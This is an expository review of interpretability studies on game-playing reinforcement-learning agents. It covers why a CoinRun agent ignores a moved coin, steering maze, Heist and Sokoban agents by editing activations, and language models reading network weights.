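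Finally, the researchers plotted the value estimate over a complete run through an altered level. They thought the estimate might have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right. They concluded that both the policy and the value function had learned to favour the end of the level over the coin.

The plot shows a single run, so it is only suggestive. The vanishing attribution could mean that the 2020 interface showed only how the network treats a coin beside the final wall, rather than coins in general.

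### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, the first author of the 2020 study, had no doubt about the main conclusion, that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, not to the coin. But Hilton raised several problems with how the team had used the interpretability tools.

First, the altered game differed from the training game in more than the coin's position. OpenAI had trained its network on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. Their absence alone could have changed the attributions, especially since the coin feature also responds to one of the squares. Hilton pointed out that OpenAI had released trained networks and interfaces for both versions, so the team could test how much the difference mattered.

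Second, the team had used the altered game both to choose the directions and to calculate their attributions. The original coin direction might still have had some positive attribution in the altered game, but too little for NMF to select it. Hilton suggested taking the directions from the ordinary game and measuring their attributions in the altered one.

Third, even a real fall in the coin's attribution has two possible causes. The layers up to 2b might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might use that response less. Hilton thought both probably contributed.

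These two causes correspond to the two factors in the attribution formula, the channel's activation and the average slope of the value. Suppose the channel has an activation of 4 at a coin at the end of a level and the slope is 0.01, giving an attribution of 0.04. The table shows three ways moving the coin could reduce this to 0.01.

| Explanation | Activation | Average slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
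| The coin feature fires less | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The coin feature matters less | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Both | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Anyone with the published weights could distinguish these two explanations by recording the coin channel's activation for coins in both positions. If the feature fires less, the label "coin" is wrong and should be something like "coin next to a wall". If it fires just as strongly but has less effect, the label is right, but the feature's effect depends on what else is on the screen.

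Hilton also warned that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading, which could explain why several of the new directions seemed to be partly about coins.

The reply doesn't affect the behavioural result, because we can see the agent run past a coin without using attribution. But it does mean that we can't use the 2021 analysis to explain why the coin's attribution disappeared.

### Different proxies for the policy and the value function

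For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues replaced most of this analysis with two simpler experiments on their own agents.

The researchers first compared the agent's average value estimates across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

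That result is striking because a value function that tracked the coin should rise sharply when a coin appears in the middle of a level. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the end in 100 steps. With a discount rate of 0.999, the value should be about 0.905. If a coin then appears 10 steps ahead and the agent heads for it, the value should jump to about 0.990.

The team also made attribution maps by taking the gradient of the value function with respect to the pixels. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Like Hilton and colleagues, they had trouble interpreting the signs of the attributions, because buzzsaws sometimes had positive ones, so they looked only at the size. They said that, judging from the maps alone, the coin might still have been somewhat important.

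The second experiment tested whether the policy and value function had learned the same substitute for the coin. The team changed the wall at the end of the level so that the character could walk through it. The value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through.

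The table compares three possible goals with what the agents did.

| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Collects the coin | Goes to the coin | Depends on the coin's position |
| Reach the end wall | Collects the coin | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Collects the coin | Runs past the coin | Passes through the wall |
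| **What the agents did** | **Collected the coin** | **Usually ran past** | **Passed through every time** |

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict success at the wall. In their 2021 account, they had thought that both favoured the end of the level, without distinguishing between reaching the wall and moving right. They had also thought that the value function might react to the coin, but the larger sample showed no such reaction.

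The disagreement is possible because the value output doesn't choose the actions. During training, the value output and the policy never conflicted. Moving right brought the character closer to the wall, so the value rose and PPO made moving right more likely. No training level continued beyond the wall, so the policy couldn't learn to stop there. The team points out that, for the same reason, an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value function were correct.

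This is a serious problem for the 2020 method, which focused on the value function. If the policy and value function can respond to different things, an accurate explanation of the value function may describe a goal the agent doesn't have.

But the new experiments don't show that the 2020 attributions were wrong, because they used a different network, trained on a different version of the game. In OpenAI's agent, the coin feature may have raised the value in ordinary levels. Positive attribution also doesn't imply that removing the coin would lower the value, because the wall alone could be enough to keep it high. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 950-image comparison with OpenAI's network and the original version of the game.

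### Does information about the coin reach the last layers?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from further up the network. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, then put it in levels where the coin had been moved and let it ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on such levels.

In one set of tests, the agent asked for help whenever its policy was uncertain, for example when no action had a high probability. A coin in an unusual place rarely made the policy uncertain enough for the agent to ask. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, after missing the coin.

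The researchers then trained two helper networks to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. One received the raw image, and the other received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both trained on levels with moved coins and did very well, but they used different strategies.

| What the helper received | Help requested with coin present | Help requested with coin absent |
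|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper called the expert when a coin appeared. The second showed no obvious response to coins and tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's late layers don't represent the coin at all.

This goes a little beyond the evidence. Asking for help near ledges worked well for the second helper, so training may not have pushed it to use a faint coin signal. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from the same activations.

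The finding also can't hold in full for OpenAI's agent. Its coin feature affected the value in ordinary levels, and the value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's 512 numbers, so some effect of the coin must have reached that layer. That effect may have been only a general sign that the level was nearly over, in which case no later layer could distinguish a coin from a wall, even though layer 2b could.

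### Could the 2020 analysis have predicted the failure?

Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI* (2022), a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of whether researchers could build on the CoinRun techniques to predict that the agent would ignore a moved coin. Predicting this failure is a harder standard to meet than explaining it afterwards.

Hilton and colleagues knew that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, and used this to explain why some attributions had unexpected signs. One of their 16 activation-based directions corresponded to a long left-facing wall, and the background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall. Any of these facts could have prompted someone to ask what the agent would do if the coin and wall were separated.

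But the four features in the main display included the coin and not the wall, so a reader who trusted the display would probably have predicted that the agent would go to the coin.

The team could have come closer to answering this question by applying its existing attribution method to the scores for moving right and jumping instead of the value. If the coin feature had little influence on those scores, that would have been a warning that the agent might not be pursuing the coin.

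Even this might have missed a simple preference for moving right, because integrated gradients doesn't explain the baseline output $F(0)$. Suppose that with every feature at zero, the score for "right" were 3 and the scores for the other eight actions were 0. The agent would then move right with probability $e^3/(e^3+8)$, or about 72%, and none of that preference would be attributed to any feature. If the agent's "goal" is partly a default like this, it would appear in the baseline scores rather than in the object detectors.

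Deleting the coin feature would also have been an obvious experiment, since Hilton and colleagues did this for buzzsaws and enemies. A large drop in success would have shown that the agent relied on the coin. Given what we now know, the agent would more likely have kept completing levels. That alone would not have ruled out that it sought the coin, since it might have had other ways to detect it, as it did with buzzsaws.

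The most informative test would have been to paint a coin into a frame from the middle of a level, slightly above the character's path, and check whether the probability of jumping changed. Nanda's list recommends a similar starting point, a pair of nearly identical inputs that lead to different actions. If the agent had acted the same with and without the coin, that would have been a warning that it might not be pursuing the coin.

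A researcher who thinks of painting a coin into a frame can just as easily move the coin in the game and watch the agent play. CoinRun takes little compute to run, so the internal analysis saves little work once a researcher has the right question. The analysis would be more valuable if it helped researchers find that question, for example by showing that the policy depends on direction and hardly at all on the coin that earns the reward, but the 2020 study did not do this.

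### Later attempts at prediction

Nobody appears to have published a direct answer to Nanda's question. The draft *Saliency as causality* changed how a CoinRun agent responded to buzzsaws and chasms, but it didn't test the agent with the coin moved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists predicting behaviour in new situations as an unsolved problem. It says that mathematically guaranteeing how a large, general system will behave is well beyond current methods.

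Predicting an agent's behaviour might depend heavily on small internal details, as work on maze agents shows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to influence its choice more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined how such choices varied between agents and found that an agent's choice between a green line and a red line was clearly correlated with its choice between the gem and the red line.

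A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow object through either colour channel, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. An apparent preference for shape or colour comes partly from which channel the agent happens to use. Two agents with identical training rewards could therefore pursue different objects later. A researcher would have to examine each agent to know which object it would pursue, which is a good reason to look inside the network.

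Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made more progress by predicting an agent's choices from its training history, without examining the inside of the network. They trained 298 agents, in one or two stages, to reach coloured shapes in mazes, and then tested them on 276 pairs of objects in new combinations.

The researchers first checked that the agents had consistent preferences to predict. They gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

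$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A score difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly identified the more popular object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. This accuracy measures how orderly the preferences are, not how well they can be predicted from training.

For the prediction itself, Brown and Young represent an agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences, and simulate how training would change them. In the simplest case, with one goal object $g$ and no distractors, the numbers move in whatever direction increases

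$$J = \Pi(g) + \tau\, h(\Pi(g)),$$

where $\Pi(g)$ is the predicted probability of reaching the goal. The term $h$ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and its weight $\tau$ allows for agents that don't pursue their goal perfectly. The final numbers then predict what the agent will choose between objects it has never seen together. The researchers report strong accuracy, including for types of training that they had not used to fit the method.

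They also found that early learning can block later learning. When the goals in two stages of training shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Something similar may happen in CoinRun. An agent early in training can collect some coins just by moving right, and once that habit earns most of the reward, the agent has little more to gain by learning to value the coin itself. Nobody has tested this by tracking a CoinRun agent's preferences through training.

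To apply the method to CoinRun, someone would also have to choose the features that might matter. The researchers knew which features to include for the mazes because they had built every object from a colour and a shape. In CoinRun, whoever applied the method would have to think of the wall and the direction of travel as well as the coin.

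## What remains unexplained inside such agents, and what have later studies added?

The 2020 study found object detectors in one layer of the network and showed that two of them affect what the agent does. It didn't explain how the network builds those detectors from pixels, or how their signals lead to an action. Later studies of similar agents have explained parts of this process, and one traces a puzzle-solving agent's plan from the input image to its next move.

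### What the 2020 study left out

Attribution treats the eight layers between layer 2b and the outputs as a single function and measures only how much each activation contributed to the result. If a map shows that a buzzsaw lowers the value by 0.03, we still don't know which later layers respond to the buzzsaw, or how a buzzsaw ahead leads the network to assign a high probability to jumping.

The maps also can't show how the network combines objects. Suppose the value falls by 0.06 when an enemy and a chasm are both in view, but doesn't change when only one is. If the network computes this by multiplying the two signals, integrated gradients gives each object an attribution of −0.03. The map would look the same if each object independently lowered the value by 0.03. Hilton and colleagues thought the higher layers contained combinations of objects, but they couldn't decipher those combinations.

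The layers below 2b are also unexplained. One channel in layer 2b depends on about 16,000 weights: 2,352 in layer 1a, 12,800 in layer 2a and 800 of its own. The team inferred that these weights detect small configurations of pixels but did not work out from the weights which pixels make up a coin.

Hilton and colleagues avoided the question of how to interpret memory by using a network without any. They listed memory among their open questions, along with abstract features such as anticipated events, and wondered whether any method based on example images would be enough to understand these. The simulator project described earlier was one attempt to replace single images with sequences.

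### The authors' own standards

Hilton and colleagues wanted interpretability research to have four qualities. The first is scalability, meaning that the lessons should have some chance of applying to harder problems and larger networks. The second is trustworthiness, meaning that an explanation should be faithful to the network and, even if incomplete, not fatally biased. The third is exhaustiveness, or explaining every essential feature, although they accepted that this may be impossible at scale. Fourth, a method shouldn't need much more computation than training did, and ideally shouldn't require people to train the network differently.

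The 2020 study does well on computation, since attributing the value for 2,000 observations, with ten gradients each, takes 20,000 gradient calculations, far fewer than the 2 billion training steps. But the team trained a different network from the usual one to make it easier to interpret. People also had to label the features by eye, which is work that the standard doesn't count.

The evidence that the study's interpretations are trustworthy is mixed. The weight edits support two of the labels, but the coin's positive attribution suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the coin, which turned out to be wrong. The study is weakest on exhaustiveness, since it explained only one of eight layers, and repeated editing removed only about half of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. Scalability was an open question in 2020 because the team had simplified the network and studied only one game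 in depth.

### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini and colleagues studied a network about ten times as large, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It belonged to one of the cheese-seeking maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. When the cheese wasn't in its usual corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, the researchers correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

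To test the 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly encoded the cheese's position, but also something else about the maze.

The team then removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to a chosen square by raising one activation at the matching position. They measured success by the probability of each action along the direct path, averaged geometrically so that long and short paths are comparable:

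$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $a_t$ is the action that continues along the path. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the path without a detour 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

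The experiment shows that changing one number out of 32,768 can alter an agent's route. It also shows that object-tracking channels can exist in a deep network that nobody simplified for the purpose, which is encouraging for scalability. But it doesn't explain how the later layers convert a position into a series of turns.

### An agent with several targets

The closest follow-up to the CoinRun study is the Heist study, which copied Hilton's design of five convolutional layers. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a lock, and a gem lies behind the last lock. The researchers trained the agent for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels, because the small network didn't learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels.

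They first asked how the network tells its targets apart. They recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, made four versions of the screen, each with a different key or the gem at the end of the maze. In the later convolutional layers, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for all four objects, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. The level of activation differed by object. For example, a channel might average −6 with the blue key and −4 with the green one throughout the walk.

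If the activation level identifies the target, shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount might change where the agent goes. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The unaltered agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. After they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, a shift of only 0.3 redirected it. However, the researchers found it difficult to predict which shift would select which object.

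Their explanation is a mechanism they call spatial gating. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant early in a level makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent should be looking for a different key. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a negative shift leads the agent to the red key.

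The best evidence for spatial gating comes from setting the activations in chosen regions to zero. When the researchers did this in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth, although nothing blocked the other three. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed regions. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The researchers describe negative activations both as marking places to visit and as suppressing future targets, but the test supports only the first description. If the negative values were suppressing a target, removing them should have attracted the agent to it.

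The 2020 method would have missed this mechanism, because it used activations after ReLU, which are never negative, and gave no attribution to zeros.

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent should collect next and which way it should move.

| Layer | Direction of movement | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
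| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 (dense) | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 (dense) | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 (dense) | 21.1% | 20.4% |

They conclude that the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers work out how to reach it. This begins to explain what the CoinRun study left open, but the division isn't sharp, because direction was almost as readable in conv3a as in fc2. The last row is also strange, because the layer that produces the action scores should contain the direction most clearly.

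Several of the experiments used activations that the network would rarely or never produce on its own. For example, the researchers set single activations in a channel to high values to attract the agent to different objects, and most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such tests can show what the weights are capable of without showing what the agent normally does. Setting a region to zero is more convincing because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network. The gating pattern appeared in other versions from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels drifted.

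### Sparse autoencoders

If one channel responds to four objects, it may contain several features that a better method could separate. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders for this. NMF compresses a layer's 32 channels into a smaller number of features, whereas a sparse autoencoder expands them into a larger number and keeps most of them at zero for any given input. In the simplest version, it turns the activations $a$ into features $f$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat a$:

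$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat a = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training minimizes

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once.

The Heist researchers trained autoencoders with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played almost exactly as well with the reconstructed activations. But the features were no cleaner than the channels, since a single feature could still redirect the agent to several different objects, depending on its strength. The researchers took this as evidence that the network shares channels between targets. That conclusion depends on the sparsity penalty having been strong enough. With a weak penalty, an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly by copying its channels, and its features would then mix targets wherever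 the channels do.

DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, had more success with an agent that plays Ms. Pacman. DuPlessie applied an autoencoder with 2,048 features, keeping only the 50 strongest for each frame, to the 512 activations just before the output. At that point, a feature's effect on each action score is its strength multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the last step from feature to action easy to explain, but not the earlier steps.

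One feature was active in about 1% of frames, when the character was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It favoured going up or continuing left over turning back. Another was active when the character was losing its last life. This kind of agent learns to predict future reward. Recognizing that the game is over makes the prediction more accurate, although DuPlessie thought learning this feature brought no benefit because the agent can do nothing at that point.

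About 80% of the features never activated in 1,000 test games. Since 50 features are active in each frame, the remaining 410 or so must have been active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie notes that features active in more than 10% of frames are unlikely to be interpretable. Some features were much rarer than that, but two examples are too few to show how many of them a person could understand.

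### Grouping situations instead of objects

A network might also group frames by situation, such as standing on a ledge below a higher one. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, looked for such groups in four Procgen games, including CoinRun. They added a component that reduces each frame's features to a point on a plane, assigns the point to one of eight clusters, and passes the cluster's number back to the policy. Agents with this component played about as well as agents without it.

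In Ninja, one cluster contained frames of the character about to jump to a higher ledge, and another contained its final approach to the mushroom that earns the reward. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and mostly agreed that each cluster showed one consistent skill, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 across three games. A comparison with randomly sorted clips would make this result easier to interpret.

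The clusters revealed a possible flaw in the Ninja agent. It entered the "final approach" cluster when the right-hand wall appeared, even if no mushroom was there. In one such episode, it went back and forth on a ledge for a long time. This resembles the CoinRun agent's indifference to the coin, and here the internal analysis suggested that the agent was responding to the wall. But the evidence is only a few frames, and nobody moved the wall and the mushroom separately to check.

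Zhang and colleagues argue that agents form such clusters naturally. Their own comparison weakens this claim, because an ordinary agent's features showed no clear clusters in a standard two-dimensional plot. The added component also pulls similar frames closer together during training. The study therefore shows that researchers can train an agent to form such clusters without making it play much worse, but it provides less evidence about agents like Hilton's.

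### Reading a detector from its weights

ReLU makes it hard to see from the weights alone what a detector responds to, because each unit switches on or off depending on the input. Oozeer and colleagues replaced it with multiplication. In their maze agent, each unit computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, which always gives a sum of squares:

$$(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot x)^2$$

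The patterns $f_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$ come directly from the weights. For example, a unit that multiplies two inputs, and so responds only when both are present, becomes

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

One pattern adds to the output when the inputs agree, and the other subtracts from it when they differ.

The team used this to examine how one layer helps detect cheese. The strongest positive pattern responded to many parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese, and the strongest negative pattern cancelled the response to everything except the cheese. The CoinRun study doesn't explain its coin and buzzsaw detectors in this way.

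The agents learned four Procgen games about as well as comparable ReLU agents, but the method requires training a different network, which Hilton and colleagues hoped to avoid. The patterns were also hard to interpret without reference to data, and the images that activated a pattern most strongly were often uninformative. The analysis covered one layer at a time, so it doesn't yet explain a whole agent.

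### A plan traced from picture to action

The most complete account comes from studies of agents that play Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to show that a Sokoban agent forms plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out how a similar agent stores, builds and uses its plan.

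Their network consists of three layers that run three times before each move and pass their activations on to the next step as memory. The team inspected all 96 channels in these layers and found that many correspond to a direction. For example, when the "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. To test the labels, the team edited channels to make the agent take a different action.

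| Channels | Meaning of a high activation | Number | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in this direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in this direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined path | Movement in two or more directions | 29 | not listed |
| Next action, local | The agent's next move, marked at its square | 4 | 98.9% |
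| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, marked everywhere | 4 | 99.7% |
| Objects | Position of a target, box or the agent | 8 | not listed |
| No label | Unclear | 21 | not listed |

The score for agent movement was low because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

The network builds a plan step by step. The first convolutions detect boxes and targets and activate a few neighbouring squares in the direction channels. The weights between these channels then extend the path. For example, one set of weights copies an activation in the "right" channel to the next square on the right, so a path grows outward from the box. Other weights extend a path backwards from the target until the two meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete at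 the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

The last part of the mechanism turns the plan into an action. The agent-movement channels copy the pushes needed to move the boxes and add the steps the agent takes to reach them. The "next action" channels then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square. Pooling spreads that signal over the whole grid, and the dense layers use it to select the action.

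The team tested the role of memory by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this memory from the 59 channels that hold the path lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased the memory from 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. They found the same kinds of weights in four other trained networks.

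They also used what they had learned to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10×10 puzzles and tended to lose track of long paths. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 puzzle. Because the dense layers only accept the original size, they were replaced with a simple probe for this test. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether editing weights could make an agent better instead of worse, and in this case it did.

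The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two paths, but none of the path channels represents length. The agent favors shorter paths because its computation takes fewer steps to connect a box with a target along them. A preference can therefore come from how a computation unfolds, without any feature representing it. Someone who looks for goals among an agent's features could miss such a preference.

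Even this account leaves 21 channels unlabelled. Sokoban also requires little visual recognition. The agent receives a colour image, but each square of the puzzle is a single pixel, so it only has to recognize one brown pixel to identify a box. CoinRun's objects cover many pixels and appear against varied backgrounds. Nobody appears to have produced an equally complete account of an agent that has to recognize objects like these.

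### Language models that read weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues gave a language model the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls, such as untrained networks. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks. With four Atari agents, it named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, though these agents took the console's memory as input, not the screen image.

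Claude also repaired agents in a single reply. It raised the success rate of a failing agent in MountainCar, a simple driving task, from 0% to 100%, and that of a hovering LunarLander agent from 0% to 85.6%. All ten of Kundu's experiments cost $83.38. But both repaired networks implement textbook controllers, so Claude may have inserted a familiar solution without explaining the original network.

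*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) used a harder test of understanding, on networks that had memory and 1,218 weights and played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A mid-sized open model recovered a network's full set of rules in 62 of 66 replies, as confirmed by checking every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. The model was much less reliable at repair, correcting a planted fault in only 4 of 18 replies.

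The CoinRun agent is small enough to try this on. At the 2.63 tokens per weight that Kundu measured for the most compact suitable format, reading the agent's 360,000 parameters once would take about 950,000 tokens and cost about $4. Understanding them would be much harder, because the network is about 300 times as large as Crayton's and processes images.

### Does each object get its own feature?

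In the CoinRun agent, coins, buzzsaws and enemies each had their own feature, or nearly so. The maze agent had channels devoted to cheese. The Heist agent had separate object detectors only in its first layer and used the same later channels for all the targets.

The Heist researchers suggest that having several goals led to the sharing. Their comparison with the maze agent doesn't establish this, since the maze network was much larger and had more channels available. CoinRun is a better comparison because its network has nearly the same design as Heist's. The difference may come from how the agent must react to each object. A network benefits from distinguishing a coin from a buzzsaw because the agent must approach one and avoid the other. In Heist, the agent must reach three keys and a gem at different times, so the network can reuse one "go there" signal for all of them. The Sokoban agent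 also fits this idea, since most of its channels represent planned movements and only eight represent objects.

The difficulty of the task may also affect how many features a network needs. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. These agents used 1 to 11 of the 64 units in the first dense layer for Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. But agents with trainable convolutional layers used 55 to 64 units under matched conditions, so the pattern may not apply to networks like Hilton's.

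CoinRun's features may also be less separate than they look. Hilton and colleagues labelled each feature from the examples that produced the strongest responses. They would still have called a channel "buzzsaw" if it responded strongly to buzzsaws and more weakly to enemies, so they could have missed the kind of sharing found in Heist. Editing the model to remove the buzzsaw feature didn't measurably increase deaths from enemies, which limits how much sharing there can have been. A researcher could settle the question by putting different objects in the same place on the same CoinRun screen and recording how strongly each channel in layer 2b responds.
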